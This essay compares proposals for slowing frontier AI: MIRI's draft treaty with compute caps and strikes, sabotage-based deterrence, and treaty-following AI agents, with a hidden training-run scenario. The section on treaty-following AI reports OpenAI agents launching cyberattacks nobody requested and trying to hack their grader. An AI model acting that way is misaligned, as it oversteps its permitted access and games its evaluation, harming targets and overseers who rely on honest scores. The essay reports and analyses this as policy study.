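The most demanding proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty describes its numbers as guesses and says its drafters are not experts in international law.

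The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the ceiling for a training run. Before starting a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, members would report it to a new International Superintelligence Agency and hand over the training code. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead.

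Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to move to a site that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach the 10^24 ceiling but about six months to reach the lower ceiling for further training, so an owner could do a fair amount of work on existing models at an unmonitored site.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the ceiling steadily less useful. The agency would classify work on more capable or efficient AI, and on better AI chips, as either "controlled" or "banned". Its staff could interview researchers, track their employment and whereabouts, and be based in organisations that might do forbidden work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers behind the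 proposal, calls verification of the research ban a weak point. Verification has probably become weaker since, because watching a few hundred experts reveals less as AI does more of the research.

Countries would keep their existing AI services as long as the agency could verify what the chips were doing. Otherwise, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The agency could approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but members would give up the next generation of frontier models. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and argues for braking now because nobody knows where the edge is.

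#### What happens to a state that refuses

The agency's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and none of them would have a veto. A majority could send inspectors to a suspected site, and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could call for sanctions, order a member to give up chips, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

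A single member could also take these actions without the council's approval if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try sanctions and appeal to the Security Council. The treaty's council would review the attack only afterwards, and other members would promise not to treat it as a provocation.

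States that never joined would be exposed to the same attacks, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making machines abroad or disable them. This rule is meant to stop states from collecting material as members and then leaving, as North Korea did. But a state could announce its departure and keep the chips, so enforcing this rule would also depend on the threat of force.

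The legal basis for these attacks is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but a training run is not an armed attack, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. States outside the treaty would not have consented to its terms.

The larger difficulty is that the harshest provisions are for governments that reject the draft's main premise. If a government agreed with Scher that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its owner too, it would have little reason to cheat. The threat of force matters for governments that expect to control the AI and win with it, and they would be the least willing to sign. A later MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would build the agreement around a coalition led by the United States and China. That is sensible because a coalition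 that left out either country would be threatening a nuclear power.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could restrain governments without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference in training, then move to cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to bombing. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

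The idea has some clear advantages over a treaty. It needs no signatures, so no Senate minority can block it and no member can withdraw. It also relies on a fear governments already have, that a rival will gain a decisive lead. Each country would keep its full legal freedom to develop AI but could no longer expect to reach dominance safely.

But deterrence works best when everyone knows which act will bring an attack. A bid for AI dominance is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch because it looks much like ordinary commercial progress. States could also misjudge who was behind a project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how Chinese military researchers linked American power to AlphaGo, a program built by a private company to play the board game Go. A government might therefore attack a company's data centre, mistaking it for a military programme.

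Carrying out the threat may also bring losses too heavy to accept. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a preventive war with a near-equal would probably bring extremely heavy losses for the United States, and looks for ways a leading state could make its AI less threatening to rivals. Covert sabotage brings smaller losses, but it may only delay a project. It could also lead the target to hide its data centres or disconnect them from outside networks, which would make later monitoring harder. The bombing of Iran had a similar effect, because inspectors lost their access as a result.

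### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a way to prevent some breaches. Governments will increasingly use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, in their armies, intelligence services and ministries. A state could deploy agents that obey its orders except those that would violate a particular treaty. If a ministry told such an agent to conceal a data centre from inspectors, the agent would refuse, and the ministry would have to find people or other software to do it.

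If this worked, it could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. States would remain free to do anything the treaty did not prohibit, and would be legally responsible for what their agents did. The agents could interpret the treaty under the usual rules of the Vienna Convention, or under special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes.

This approach is weak because a rival would have to know which agents a government was actually using. A state could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and secretly run a different one, just as it could change an autonomous weapon's software after an inspection. Current agents also do not reliably follow instructions. In the incident that partly prompted Amodei's call to slow down, OpenAI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. For now, treaty-following agents might help an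 honest government avoid unintended breaches, but they would do little to stop a dishonest government from breaking an agreement deliberately.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who must do what | Who checks | After a breach | How to leave | What each country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagman | The US and China slow certain work when warning signs appear | Partly evaluators inside companies | Costs high enough to deter cheating | For negotiators to settle | Full freedom until the signs appear |
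| Amodei, November | American companies assess risks, accept tests and sometimes wait | Outside evaluators and the government | The government can block training | Congress repeals the law | Other countries keep full freedom |
| Salib and Goldstein | The US and China both slow down | Each other, by means they would have to agree | The US restricts trade | Resume the race and lose the trade | Its own laboratories, and for China a chance to catch up |
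| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Members keep limits that the treaty would set | A new agency | Inspection, with later steps open | Open | Depends on the limits |
| If Anyone Builds It | Members stay below 10^24 operations and stop banned research | A new agency, national intelligence and informants | Sanctions, seizure of chips, sabotage or military strikes | 12 months' notice, after giving up large clusters | Existing AI, small models and some exceptions |
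| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No legal duty | Each state's spies and satellites | Sabotage, up to bombing | Nothing to leave | Legal freedom, but no safe route to dominance |
| *Treaty-Following AI* | States use agents that obey a treaty | Someone who can confirm which agents are running | The agent refuses the order | Depends on the treaty | Whatever the treaty permits |

### A hidden training run under three of the proposals

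Suppose the United States and China have accepted a ceiling of 10^24 operations. China then secretly starts a run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 chips at an undeclared site. The run will take 29 days and pass the ceiling on the third day. On day 12, American analysts notice unusual cooling equipment in a satellite image.

#### Trade limits

Under a deal like the one Salib and Goldstein want, the United States would threaten to cut off China's supply of chips and chip-making machines. Before acting on that threat, American officials would have to convince themselves of a breach, and then convince the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make the most important machines and chips. Even if they did this within a week, China would already have the 10,000 chips it needed and could finish the training run. The penalty would begin to hurt months later, when China wanted to replace or expand its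 hardware.

If China expected a breach to bring a lasting loss of trade, that could still deter it. But China could retaliate by withholding rare-earth minerals, as it did during the trade dispute of 2025, and American companies would press for a settlement. If the United States broke the agreement, China could threaten to withhold minerals but would have no comparable control over the supply of advanced chips.

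#### The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty

The treaty could allow a faster response, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips were computing, because a hidden cluster of this size is itself a violation. Suppose the council votes for an inspection within two days and China admits the team within the required 24 hours. The inspectors arrive on day 15, when the run is about half finished and has used roughly 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit. The operators could already have sent a copy of the unfinished model elsewhere over a cable.

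The council might act more slowly. China could ask for the five days the draft allows for clarification. It could also object to particular inspectors, since both the accused and the accuser must approve them. The council could send at most 20 such inspections to one country each year unless it voted to raise the limit, so members would hesitate to use them to follow up doubtful satellite images.

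If China refused entry, the United States could declare an emergency and bomb the site on its own judgment of the evidence. China would have promised not to regard this as a provocation, but a nuclear power would be very unlikely to keep that promise while missiles were landing on its territory. If the site turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine, the attack would probably have destroyed the treaty.

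#### Sabotage

If there were no treaty and each country relied on sabotage to deter the others, the run would not break any rule. American officials would have to decide whether 10^25 operations posed a threat, and they would probably conclude that it did not, because companies routinely train larger models. The threat of sabotage might deter a much larger and more obvious project, but it would not enforce a low limit on training compute.

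If a Chinese training run alarmed the United States, a cyberattack could be the fastest response, provided that American agents already had access to the site's computers. If the agents corrupted the training secretly, the Chinese operators might mistake the damage for a technical fault and start again. Revealing themselves would make the warning clearer, but China could retaliate against American data centres. Bombing the site would carry the same risk of war as it would under the treaty, and there would be no agreed account of what China had done wrong.

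### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

In these examples, the chips exist before anyone detects the breach. Each country would accumulate more during a long pause. Gan examines this problem using Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited clusters.

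AI capabilities stand still during such a pause, but computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheated could make the same advances in less time. In Gan's example, the rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and only 5.7 months after two years. The other country would have less time to respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring. Eventually the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than a country gained from the pause, which happens after about 19 months in the example, much sooner than the five years that Plan A requires.

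Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The result also depends on how similar the two countries are. If the rival has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration. The model also includes only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk of spying, which could shorten the limit further. But the general point seems sound, and it supports limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft limits that growth only in part, because it restricts research on better chips but lets monitored factories keep producing existing designs.

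### Doubts that anyone will sign

Anton Leicht and Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that governments are ready for even the milder proposals. Leicht points out that the companies have not agreed on what "pacing" means. It could refer to a model's abilities, the amount of computing power, or how a company divides that power between research and customers. He also thinks Trump is not interested and Congress is unlikely to act in time. Singer adds that the science of verification is young and that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". But he suspects Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

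Other forecasts before the September summit were similar. The Atlantic Council warned against relying on the two leaders to slow AI down, but also against ruling it out (*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little agreement (*AI Safety*, 2026). Campbell thought a sweeping deal unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). These forecasts were about right, since the summit set no limit on AI development.

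AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues, by contrast, that a monitored slowdown is already technically workable. That seems too confident for an agreement that sets a low ceiling on the size of training runs or has to cover hidden sites. It is more plausible for very large runs in declared data centres, where a few governments could begin by counting chips. For an agreement limited to those runs, lack of political will does seem to be the larger obstacle, and none of the drafts gives Trump or Xi much reason to change his mind.
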